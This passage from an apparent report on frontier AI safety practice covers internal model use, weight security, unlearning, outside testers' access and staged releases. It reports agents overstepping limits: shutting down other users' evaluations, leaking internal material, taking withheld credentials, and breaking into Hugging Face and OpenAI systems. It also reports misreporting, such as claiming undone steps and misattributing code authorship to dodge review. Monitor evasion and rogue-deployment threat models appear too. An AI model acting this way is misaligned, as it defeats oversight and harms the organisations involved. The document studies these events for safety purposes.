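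A simulation is more informative when testers know it can detect the behaviour they are looking for. Anthropic built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, and none of its eight released models carried it out. That result alone might mean only that the test was too easy to pass. But a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flawed scoring carried out the attack in 38% of runs, so the test can detect at least that kind of misbehaviour. Testers can also write the simulated replies in advance so that every model faces the same situation. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this for agents in several languages in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, and accepted that invented tools made the test less realistic. Anthropic has made its rebuilt scenarios a standard part of pre-release testing and is adding impossible tasks, groups of agents and runs of thousands of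 turns. It expects that other gaps remain.

To avoid saturation, testers need to add harder tasks while current models still fail some of the old ones, so that the two sets overlap and the scores stay comparable. The gap between the tested model and the product is the easiest problem to address. Testers can run the same tasks with safeguards on and off, and publish both scores with the exact version and settings.

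## Limits on an unreleased model inside the company

A developer's staff often start using a new model before testers have finished evaluating it. Internal use gives the company better software sooner and shows how the model behaves on real work. It also puts the model the company understands least among its most valuable systems, including its source code, its training infrastructure and the files that hold the model itself.

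### Why the risk starts before release

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) traces the danger to two sources: a model that misbehaves on its own and an insider who misuses it. Either one needs the means to do harm, a motive and an opportunity. A new model usually has greater means than any earlier model, and the company creates much of the opportunity by connecting the model to internal systems.

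People inside a company may also get the model with fewer safeguards than customers do. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that those classifiers did not run on its contractors' chats until April 2026. The number of chats doesn't show that any contractor wanted such help, but a workforce that produces that many is hardly a small circle of trusted researchers. A malicious insider would have faced one fewer barrier than a member of the public.

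Some models never leave the company. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) describes two internal models that Anthropic covered in its August report. One is broadly similar to Claude Mythos 5, and the other is somewhat more capable. The Next Web adds that Anthropic has no plans to release the second. A safety check that starts only when a company prepares a release would miss such a model, which is one reason recent laws also cover internal use.

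### The review before Mythos Preview's first internal use

With earlier models, Anthropic let staff start working with a checkpoint as soon as its test results during training looked good enough. It added a step for Claude Mythos Preview because the model had improved so much in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says that for 24 hours the company kept it out of coding agents and similar internal tools and let only a small group use it.

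During those hours, specialists in alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and security ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. In one, they replayed a week of real prompts that staff had given to coding agents, to see what the new model would do. In another, they checked whether the model deliberately underperformed on dangerous-capability tests. Security staff tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. The team then wrote a single recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before lifting the block.

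The model refused to steal the weights or the keys, even under pressure. In one case it told the user about a malicious instruction instead of following it. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. But it also found that the model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, and that it sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it hadn't.

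Wider use then produced a few dozen significant incidents. When a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation, it shut down all similar evaluations for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. An early version also posted internal technical material on a public site, against the wishes of the person it was working for. In several cases the model obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. Anthropic attributes these incidents to reckless attempts to finish the assigned task. It admits it didn't know how risky these versions were when it first let staff use them.

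The review missed this behaviour mainly because it arose in long sessions on networked computers, which Anthropic's automated auditor does not simulate well. The small group of users also tried the model on less varied tasks than the whole company later did, and the short deadline led reviewers to focus on blatant failures. A one-day review, like a short check of a sandbox, can also miss behaviour too rare to appear until the whole company uses the model.

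In tests of how the models tended to behave, every version of Mythos Preview looked safer than the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the new model's added risk to its greater ability and the new jobs people gave it as a result. A reviewer at any developer who asks only whether a new model behaves better than the last one could therefore approve a more dangerous model.

Anthropic considers the review worthwhile and plans to repeat it for future models, with a rehearsal on an earlier checkpoint and more tests inside the agent tools that staff use. The review seems well worth a day's delay as a quick check for the worst problems, but it can't replace a gradual rollout, in which a company gives more staff access and grants more permissions only after studying the first group's records.

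### Who may use the model, and what it may do

A company can restrict an unreleased model to a few people. According to OpenAI, the research model behind most of the July break-in at Hugging Face was restricted to a small number of staff, who used it for internal research. But a few researchers can start a very large number of agents, so restricting who can use a model doesn't limit how much it does or what it can reach.

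Permissions limit the model more directly. Anthropic either runs its most autonomous internal agents in a sandbox or has a classifier screen their actions. It also automatically reviews changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect. Such reviews can fail if they rely on what the model says about itself. In one example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, the model tried to claim that a person had written code it wrote itself, to avoid a second review. The company can prevent this by having its systems, not the model, record the author of each change.

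Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of Mythos Preview's responses during internal use, or fewer than 100 in every million. Anthropic says that the attempts it detected were never subtle and often failed. This is only partly reassuring, because monitoring is more likely to miss subtle attempts.

Most of these attempts came when the model lacked access it needed for its task or when a fault blocked its work. Strict permissions therefore give an agent more obstacles to work around. Loose permissions would be worse, because an agent with access to everything can do great damage by mistake. Giving agents a quick way to ask a person for access would probably prevent some of the attempts without this danger.

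Companies have tended to monitor the most familiar kinds of work. Before July, OpenAI was monitoring the written reasoning of a "significant majority" of its internal coding agents, but it was not monitoring the tests that went wrong. Anthropic has since widened its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal work by its most advanced agents. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

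A company that monitors 99% of its agents can still leave much of the risk in place if the other 1% have the most powerful permissions. Among the problems in Anthropic's August risk report, thezvi lists a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

### Protecting the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a thief who copies them escapes all of the developer's safeguards. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, identified 38 ways an attacker might steal or misuse weights. They also described five levels of security, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states.

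In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It thought Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its own agents had grown too numerous for its older access controls. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. It cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing (always open) access to systems that hold weights. It also set its computing clusters to block all unapproved outbound traffic.

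Developers can also make a model harder to steal by limiting how fast data can leave their network, because the model's files are so large. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte. A thief sending out 100 megabytes a second could copy it in under three hours. If the company capped outbound traffic at one megabyte a second, the theft would take almost 12 days, and the security team would have that long to notice it. Anthropic adopted limits of this kind in May 2025. They do much less against an insider who can copy the files onto a physical device.

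Security teams, which used to plan mainly for thieves and disloyal staff, now also have to plan for the model. Between 13 and 19 July, agents in OpenAI's tests gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, so an attacker may start from a machine the company provided. In response, OpenAI is tightening its sandboxes, its networks and access to model weights. These limits slow research because the people who study and improve a model also need its weights.

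### Outside views of the companies' safeguards

Most of what the public knows about internal safeguards comes from the companies. METR's first Frontier Risk Report, from May 2026, is the main exception. For it, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings.

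METR investigated whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. It examined what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. Its evidence on ability came from six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

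On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to begin a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

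METR also had one of its researchers spend weeks at Anthropic testing the company's monitoring by playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher managed to disable or fool the existing monitors with modest effort, but was able to plan in private. METR said the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes. Current models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so METR judged that it would be very hard for them to evade the monitors in the same way. This conclusion covers models from early 2026 and depends on written reasoning staying informative.

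OpenAI's July incident fits METR's findings fairly well. For days the agents did work that nobody had approved, though this was not quite a rogue deployment because staff had started them for authorised tests. Once OpenAI investigated seriously, it was able to shut them down. The warnings missed before then suggest that an agent needs little stealth to avoid detection if nobody is looking for it.

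Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, are more critical of the companies. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that Chan said at a September briefing that models inside the companies often haven't gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan thought this might have contributed to some of the recent incidents, but he didn't name any. He also suggested that companies' published evaluations may not represent how they have actually used a model.

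The gaps in Anthropic's reviews of Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 support the last point. Chan's statement about safeguards is too broad to describe all internal use, since both companies were already monitoring many of their coding agents, but it is accurate for the tests that went wrong. Anthropic says that its security drive in the spring missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms.

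It's also hard to judge how much has changed since. Gioino reports that in late September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months. An outsider can't easily tell whether the new safeguards failed or the new monitoring worked. There is also no agreed standard to measure the companies against, because AISI still has to develop, with industry and others, the practices it called for in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*.

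METR argues that outsiders should assess a whole company at regular intervals rather than one model at its public release. This would better suit the risks of internal use, because an assessor could examine the company's unreleased models and how it monitors them. The assessor would still depend on the company to say which models exist and what they are doing.

### How OpenAI withdrew its research model

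When internal limits fail, a company may have to withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with the research model that had led the attack on Hugging Face. The table combines information from OpenAI's technical report and the updates it posted at the time.

| Date in July | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 20 | Blocked the ExploitGym test from running and cut off network access from its research sandboxes |
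| By 23 | Reported that it had shut down all work with the model's family, and locked down the weights |
| 25 | Stopped all training and use of the model and of other models derived from it |
| 28 | Announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access |
| 29 | Shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which had seen little use |

OpenAI moved the model family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies that researchers kept elsewhere, and began replacing the encryption keys. It did not say whether it had destroyed any of the checkpoints. Keeping the weights lets investigators study what went wrong, but the company then has to guard a model it considers too dangerous to use.

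Withdrawing a research model is harder than switching off one program, because the model exists as many checkpoints and staff may have trained other models from it. OpenAI found the last checkpoint six days after it had reported that all work with the model family had been shut down. A company that kept a complete list of a model's copies and the models trained from it from the start could act faster and be more certain that it had finished.

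Material left by a model's agents can also remain usable after the model is withdrawn. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running a different internal model found material left by the earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's package store. OpenAI therefore had to rebuild the affected systems as well as remove the model.

OpenAI could give up this model relatively easily because it had no customers and OpenAI had never meant to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the break-in, was still on sale in August, with the safeguards that had been left out of the test. Withdrawing a widely used internal model would make a company's staff much less productive, so the company might hesitate longer.

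### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

All of these limits leave the dangerous ability in the model and are meant to control who can use it. A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data to try to keep the model from acquiring the ability.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and filtered out text that might teach a model about biological threats. A list of suspicious terms first flagged documents, and a trained classifier then decided which of those to remove. The first step took little computing and cleared most documents, so the filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The researchers then compared the filtered models with one trained on the full data, using questions on related but less dangerous knowledge.

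The filtered models did much worse on those questions, with no measurable loss in unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as much as models could withstand when their developers had added protections only after the main training. Earlier methods of that kind had often failed within a few dozen steps.

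The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or gave them a search tool that found it. No defence in the study, even filtering combined with later protections, held up against both further training and supplied information. Filtering is therefore most useful where the information is hard to find, or where a model has to combine many pieces of it without help. The models were also far smaller than those of 2026, and a much larger model might work out some of what the filter removed.

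AISI got a less encouraging result on durability in October 2026. In *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models*, it studied models trained on proteins instead of ordinary text. It found that filtering reduced the unwanted ability while largely sparing others, but was "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

The two studies are compatible because they involve different models and different kinds of data. A language model needs a wide range of facts and methods to give useful advice about a weapon, and 300 million tokens may not be enough to teach them. A protein model has a narrower task, so a smaller amount of further training might restore what it lacks. Whatever the reason, a developer can't assume that a filter that withstood further training in one kind of model will do so in another.

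Filtering also requires the developer to choose what to remove before the main training begins, months before anyone can test the finished model. If the filter misses something important, the only complete fix is to retrain the model. A filter that removes too much makes the model less useful for vaccine research, and restoring that knowledge for trusted scientists is harder than switching off a classifier. Filtering looks much less promising for cybersecurity, because finding and repairing software flaws requires most of the knowledge an attacker needs.

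### Removing knowledge afterwards

Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a trained model, which researchers call unlearning. The usual approach trains the model to perform poorly on dangerous material while keeping its ordinary performance. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced one such method, which alters the model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text. The method lowered scores on questions about biological and cyber threats nearly to the level of guessing and changed general ability little.

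A model that scores low after unlearning may still have the knowledge. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger designed a test to distinguish missing knowledge from hidden knowledge. They retrained a model on some of the facts it had supposedly unlearned, then tested it on the others, which it couldn't have inferred from the first group. If unlearning had erased the facts, the model should have failed. It recovered 88% of its original accuracy, so most of the information must still have been in the weights.

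Unlearning takes much less compute than training again, and it can help against people who use a model only through the developer's service. It is a weak defence once someone has the weights. Filtering the training data has been a stronger defence, at least in language models, but it helps only if the developer planned for it before training.

For a closed model, resistance to retraining matters mainly if the weights are leaked or stolen, because otherwise the developer controls who may retrain it. A developer with excellent security might reasonably rely on classifiers and keep the knowledge in the model for legitimate research. A developer that plans to publish its weights or doubts it can protect them from a determined state has much more reason to filter that knowledge out of the training data. AISI has also tested whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited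 information. To the extent that they can, restricting access to the original tool protects people less.

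## What outside testers are allowed to see

Outside testers can find only what their access lets them look for. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, AISI and Apollo Research, a specialist testing organisation, had less than a week to evaluate it. The European Union's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out this gap and proposes a common way to describe what testers get, with separate categories for access to the model, information about it, and time.

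A developer can give outside testers generous documentation, time or model access while limiting the other two. A tester who gets hundreds of pages of documents but only three days has no time to use them. Deeper access to the model can partly make up for a short test, because the tester learns more from each query. Full documentation is still a poor substitute for inspecting the model when the tester is looking for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers.

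### Three levels of access

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it and read its reasoning; try earlier checkpoints and a version without refusal training; switch filters on and off | System prompt and tools; topics in the training data; how the safeguards work and perform; the developer's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 business days |
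| AL2 | Also fine-tune it, and see how probable it finds each possible next word | Also the developer's test methods and the model's settings | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Also read and change its internal activity, and inspect the filters directly | Also a breakdown of the training data, full test reports and transcripts, and rules for staff access | More than 20 business days |

A model may do badly on questions about practical virology even though it has the knowledge to answer them. With AL1 access, a tester can use the version without refusal training, turn off the filters and read the model's reasoning. If the score stays low, refusals are probably not the cause. If an earlier checkpoint scored much higher, the tester has reason to be suspicious, but still can't tell whether later training erased the knowledge or hid it.

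AL2 makes hidden knowledge easier to find. If the model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question 1% of the time, a tester who sees only its answers has a 37% chance of not seeing the right one in 100 tries (0.99^100). A tester who sees the probability of each answer needs only one query. The tester can also retrain the model on some of the answers, as Deeb and Roger did with unlearned facts. This could show that the model already had the knowledge, but not why it had failed to use it.

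With AL3 access, the tester could check whether the developer had tried to remove virology from the model, and whether the developer's staff had ever recorded a higher score. The model's internal activity might also show signs of deliberate underperformance. But in AISI's sandbagging game, honest models showed such signs too, and fine-tuning on correct answers worked better. At least with current methods, moving from AL1 to AL2 therefore seems to help more in finding hidden abilities than moving from AL2 to AL3. AL3's documents may be more useful than its access to the model's internals.

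Charnock and colleagues think the leading companies could provide AL2, and several have already offered parts of it. In January 2026 they knew of no outside tester that had received full internal access to a closed model, but they relied on public information, so some testers may have had more access than was publicly reported. They interpret the EU code as requiring at least AL1, though the code's wording is only "appropriate" access.

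### Who tests, and what they get

The UK's AISI has asked developers for models with their safeguards off, the ability to fine-tune them, and regular technical discussions with the staff who know the models best. It prepares its methods and drafts its reports before it receives a model, so that it can start testing at once. In 2024 it planned three tiers of testing: automated tests that take a few days, tests with some manual work that take one to two weeks, and expert testing that can take several weeks. With quality checks and reporting, even the automated tier takes a week or two.

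Less than a week is therefore barely enough for the lightest tier, but it can be enough to answer a particular question. AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra on its Zero Energy range in four days in November 2026, which was possible because an agent can attack a network around the clock and many copies can work in parallel. Testers can't speed up a trial with human novices in the same way.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI have had unusually close access to some safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave them several versions of their filters, details of how the safeguards were built, lists of known weaknesses, and the scores the filters assigned, according to Charnock and colleagues. As government bodies, they can also draw on intelligence about attackers that private testers never see.

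METR tests models before release, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and also assesses whole companies. Developers give it access and tokens, but it has sometimes had to rely on their statements for other information. In one evaluation, OpenAI only attested that its own findings didn't contradict METR's.

Specialist organisations such as Irregular and Apollo Research cover narrower areas; Apollo, for example, has examined models for deception. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators alongside METR, and mentions early discussions with Hugging Face. The public knows much less about what these organisations are allowed to see than about METR's terms.

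### Days instead of weeks

In July 2026 some testers said their time with new models was shrinking, in some cases from weeks to days. They told Axios that researchers often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on use (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*).

A cap on tokens per minute can change a test's result. AISI's suite of 96 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each and 50 million tokens per attempt, could use up to 24 billion tokens. If the connection allowed 2 million tokens a minute, the full suite would take more than eight days, even if no one else was using it. A tester with four days would have to cut the number of attempts or the token budget, and a smaller budget can make a dangerous model score below a threshold. OpenAI eventually let METR's investigators use 400 million tokens a minute of a model already on sale, enough to run the same suite in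 an hour. An unreleased model may have fewer machines to run on, but this suggests that developers can raise these limits a great deal when they want to.

Harder tests also cost more to build. A client asked EquiStamp, a testing company, for a version of a popular cyber benchmark based on serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that each flaw would cost $50,000 to $100,000, or $1 million to $2 million for 20. EquiStamp would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One leading AI company suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would save money by running the test on other people's systems.

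Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed the short deadlines and limited connections to the work being voluntary. Companies don't have to let testers in, so "you have to stay on their good side". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued that outsiders should test models during training, because a misaligned model could already do harm then.

### METR at OpenAI and Anthropic

After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to let METR investigate what their agents had done, on quite different terms.

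| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Seven agreed questions about agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack | Four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems |
| Time | Six days on site, over three visits | Eight weeks at first; both sides can agree to extend |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July | Extends beyond the dates of the incidents |
| Data | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning; over 70,000 messages and files | Wide-ranging access, including transcripts |
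| Staff | Conversations with nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |
| Publication | METR could describe the scope and terms; OpenAI could redact other non-public information | No veto under terms announced in October; redactions only in set categories |

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how extra visits, beyond the two days OpenAI had planned, improved the evidence. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. With only two days, they would have had to rely on this selection by the company they were investigating. After they raised concerns about completeness, OpenAI ran a simpler search for every agent that had used the main message board and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already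 had. The investigators then chose 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

The investigation also didn't cover OpenAI's earlier incidents in training, its safeguards, its planned repairs, or how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators couldn't query the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either. They had too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

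This falls short of what METR had proposed in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR said a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI did give outsiders access while its own inquiry was still under way, and they published within a month of agreeing the terms. A narrow investigation can quickly give the public basic facts, but it can't show whether the causes remain.

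The agreement with Anthropic allows much more time, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as long as METR thinks necessary. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors, and encouraged staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't block METR's reports on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes these terms.

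### Access against security

Wider access lets testers find more, but it also exposes secrets to more people and creates more places where a model runs without its safeguards. An outsider with access to the filters learns where they are weak, which attackers could exploit. Even the probabilities of a model's next words can reveal parts of its design. Testers who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

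Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing protections from other industries. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let testers work through a controlled connection. It can log what testers do and give them accounts that expire automatically and open only what their job requires. Testers can read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Experimental tools would allow calculations on secret data without revealing it, but they are still too slow or awkward for routine use.

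Testers have their own secrecy rules. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. AISI uses one codename for the company and another for the test.

Most of these measures protect the developer's secrets, and they would have done little to prevent the break-ins of 2026. A model can stay on its developer's servers while the agent it controls attacks someone from the tester's sandbox. Guarding against that risk requires the isolation and live monitoring that Anthropic now demands of outside firms.

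Monitoring can conflict with keeping test questions secret. AISI has asked for guarantees that developers won't log its tests, since a developer that kept the questions could train its next model to pass them. But a developer that keeps no record can't help spot an agent that leaves its sandbox. The tester could run the live monitor and keep the records itself, which would protect the questions but make the tester's security even more important.

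### Payment, redaction and dismissals

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, but in six days it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Free access doesn't pay salaries, so it is less of a temptation than a fee. METR still depends on OpenAI for that access, because it couldn't have analysed so much material otherwise. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no shares in Anthropic and should not depend on it financially. A large firm with many clients can avoid financial dependence more easily than a small one that relies on a few developers' contracts.

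Testers can also soften their own reports. Wijk and colleagues admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had affected their judgement during editing and negotiations over redactions, but they stood by their substantive conclusions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR avoided inviting comparisons between the four companies, though such comparisons might be what a customer or regulator most wants. METR said future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose.

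Redactions can leave the public with a conclusion and little of the evidence. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still disclose the redactions and describe what was missing. For that assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories announced three weeks earlier, in October. Either the assessment had separate terms or that promise covers less than it seems to.

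These terms were still better than the ones METR had for a review published on 20 October. Anthropic could have vetoed that review, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions.

Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the OpenAI investigation, doubts that trusted insiders are enough. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement, because the science is young and companies rarely make claims that an auditor could cleanly check. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, likewise stressed expertise and repeatable tests alongside access. Other researchers can't repeat a test if a company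 has removed its details. Some details need to stay secret, but a second outside team could examine them under the same confidentiality rules.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the way regulators station examiners inside large banks. Unlike a bank, however, Anthropic can end the arrangement.

Outside testers also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that an investigation found they had broken its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with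 METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher whose job includes talking to METR could still share something that company policy protects. An outsider can't judge that without seeing the policy and the messages. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, other employees may now hesitate to answer testers' questions. A written rule on what staff may tell outside testers, agreed before an investigation starts, would protect the employees and the company's secrets.

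## Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, a developer opens a new model to a small group first and to wider groups later, with checks between the steps. This lets people who fix software use new abilities before attackers can, and it lets the developer see how the model behaves in real work while few outsiders can misuse it.

### Who gets in, and with which safeguards

Early groups often get weaker safeguards than the public will. A security engineer may have to write a working attack to find out how serious a flaw is, and a filter can't easily distinguish that engineer's requests from a criminal's. The developer therefore checks who the early users are and which systems they protect, and logs what they do with the model.

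Vetting also fails sometimes. Suppose each organisation has a 0.5% chance that a password thief or disloyal employee will misuse its access. With 50 organisations, the chance of misuse in at least one is 22% (1 − 0.995^50). With 200 it is 63%, and with 650 it is 96%. The 0.5% is invented, but the group sizes are close to those of real programmes in 2026. A developer with a large programme should expect some misuse and be ready to cut off access quickly.

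The developer also needs evidence before it opens the next stage, and the first stage provides only a limited amount. If 50 organisations use a model and none misuses it, up to 6% of similar organisations could still do so, by the rule of three (3/50). Vetted partners are also more trustworthy than the public, and if they use the model without its filters, they don't test whether the filters work. The developer has to test the filters separately, for example by paying outsiders to attack them.

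How much the developer can undo depends on where the model runs. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can suspend a customer, add a filter or withdraw the model, though it can't take back an attack program the model has already written. Once it publishes the weights, it loses all of these options permanently, as AISI points out. A developer should therefore publish weights only if it could accept anyone using the model's full abilities.

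### From GPT-2 to Project Glasswing

OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write passable news stories. It feared that people would use the model for spam and disinformation, so in February it published only a small version, with 124 million weights. Larger versions followed in May and August. In November, after reporting no strong evidence of misuse, it published the full model, with 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI could have stopped at any stage, but it could not have withdrawn the versions it had already published. Two researchers had already published their own copy of the full-size model in August.

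InfoQ (2026) reports that when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 without a public release, some people online recalled OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019 and asked whether Anthropic's caution was marketing. Anthropic had stronger evidence of risk than OpenAI did, because its model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison, a software developer, wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that the restriction sounded necessary to him.

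Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the programme as a head start for defenders of critical software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, the programme began with nearly 50 partners, and Anthropic later invited about 150 more.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws soon replaced finding them as the bottleneck. Many partners also use the model to write patches and to check new code before they release it. Anthropic offered trusted security teams the tools it had built to help partners search for flaws faster.

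### One model, two products

By June Anthropic had begun a second stage, splitting the model line in two. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that block or limit risky work. The dangerous ability was still as dangerous as before, so the wider release depended on the safeguards. Anthropic has kept this arrangement for its latest pair, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, described in its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

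The safeguards seem to affect ordinary users only slightly. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered the safeguards. The same table gives only the Mythos score for cyber tasks, so it doesn't show how much less useful Fable is to a security engineer.

Organisations apply for Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme for either cybersecurity or the life sciences. By default, Anthropic keeps their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days to check for misuse. Some security teams handle material too sensitive for Anthropic to keep, so it is building a system that runs the checks on records in the customer's own storage. Until that system is ready, eligible cyber customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic would keep nothing may continue on those terms. This exception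 is a weakness because it leaves Anthropic with fewer records of what some users do with its strongest cyber model.

Vetting users also does not control the agents they run. In AISI's July tests, Mythos 5 ran without cyber safeguards, and agents went beyond their permitted limits although nobody meant any harm. The model also ran without these safeguards at partner organisations, and at the end of August Anthropic was still developing containment practices for them.

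Anthropic once had to reverse a stage of release when it withdrew Mythos 5 under US export controls. It later restored access for a set of American organisations after the government approved. Anthropic could not have withdrawn the model if it had published the weights. But the withdrawal also cut off defenders who were using the model, so anyone who relies on a restricted model needs a plan for losing access.

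### Vetted access at OpenAI and Google

On 1 September, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly but would at first limit the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This plan lets ordinary customers use the rest of the model without waiting, but the safeguards have to work from the first day, and some cyber requests still got through in OpenAI's own jailbreak tests.

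Google began the release of Gemini 4 Carbon with a short stage of restricted access. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) introduced the model on 28 October as Google's strongest. The first users were selected cyber defenders, and Google planned to add more through its Fairwind programme. According to KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), Fairwind has more than 650 partners and is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms. Applicants go through a background check. Only their internal security teams may use the model, and they may not pass the access on. Their use is logged, and they need a phishing-resistant login.

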